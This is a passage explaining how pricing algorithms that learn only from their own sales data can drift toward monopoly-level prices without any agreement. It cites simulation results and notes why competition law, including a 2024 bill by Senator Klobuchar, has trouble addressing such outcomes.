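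Random price tests at the start are not enough to prevent this mistake. In Baek and colleagues' model, sellers test prices independently for a while, then stop and always post the price that looks best. If both start below the competitive price, both raise their prices, which makes the prices correlated in their data. This lowers their estimates of how strongly demand responds to price, and prices keep rising. In one set of simulations, the competitive price was 0.67, the monopoly price was 1, and both sellers' tests averaged 0.66. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the competitive price, and the rest ended close to the monopoly price. More variation in the initial tests weakened the effect.

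Watching rivals' prices removes the omitted variable only if a seller watches every rival that matters, including those on other websites and in local shops. Seeing those prices can also cause problems. In Cho and Williams's model, sellers see each other's prices and mistake chance correlation for a reaction by their rivals. Hansen and colleagues cite work by Calvano and others in which pricing programs that see each other's prices learn to punish price cuts.

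Competition law has trouble with this because high prices that move together don't prove an agreement. Cho and Williams argue that investigators would need evidence about the algorithm itself. They discuss a bill that US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024, aimed at algorithms that use competitors' non-public data. Each UCB program uses only its own seller's prices and profits, so a rule about competitors' data wouldn't cover it.
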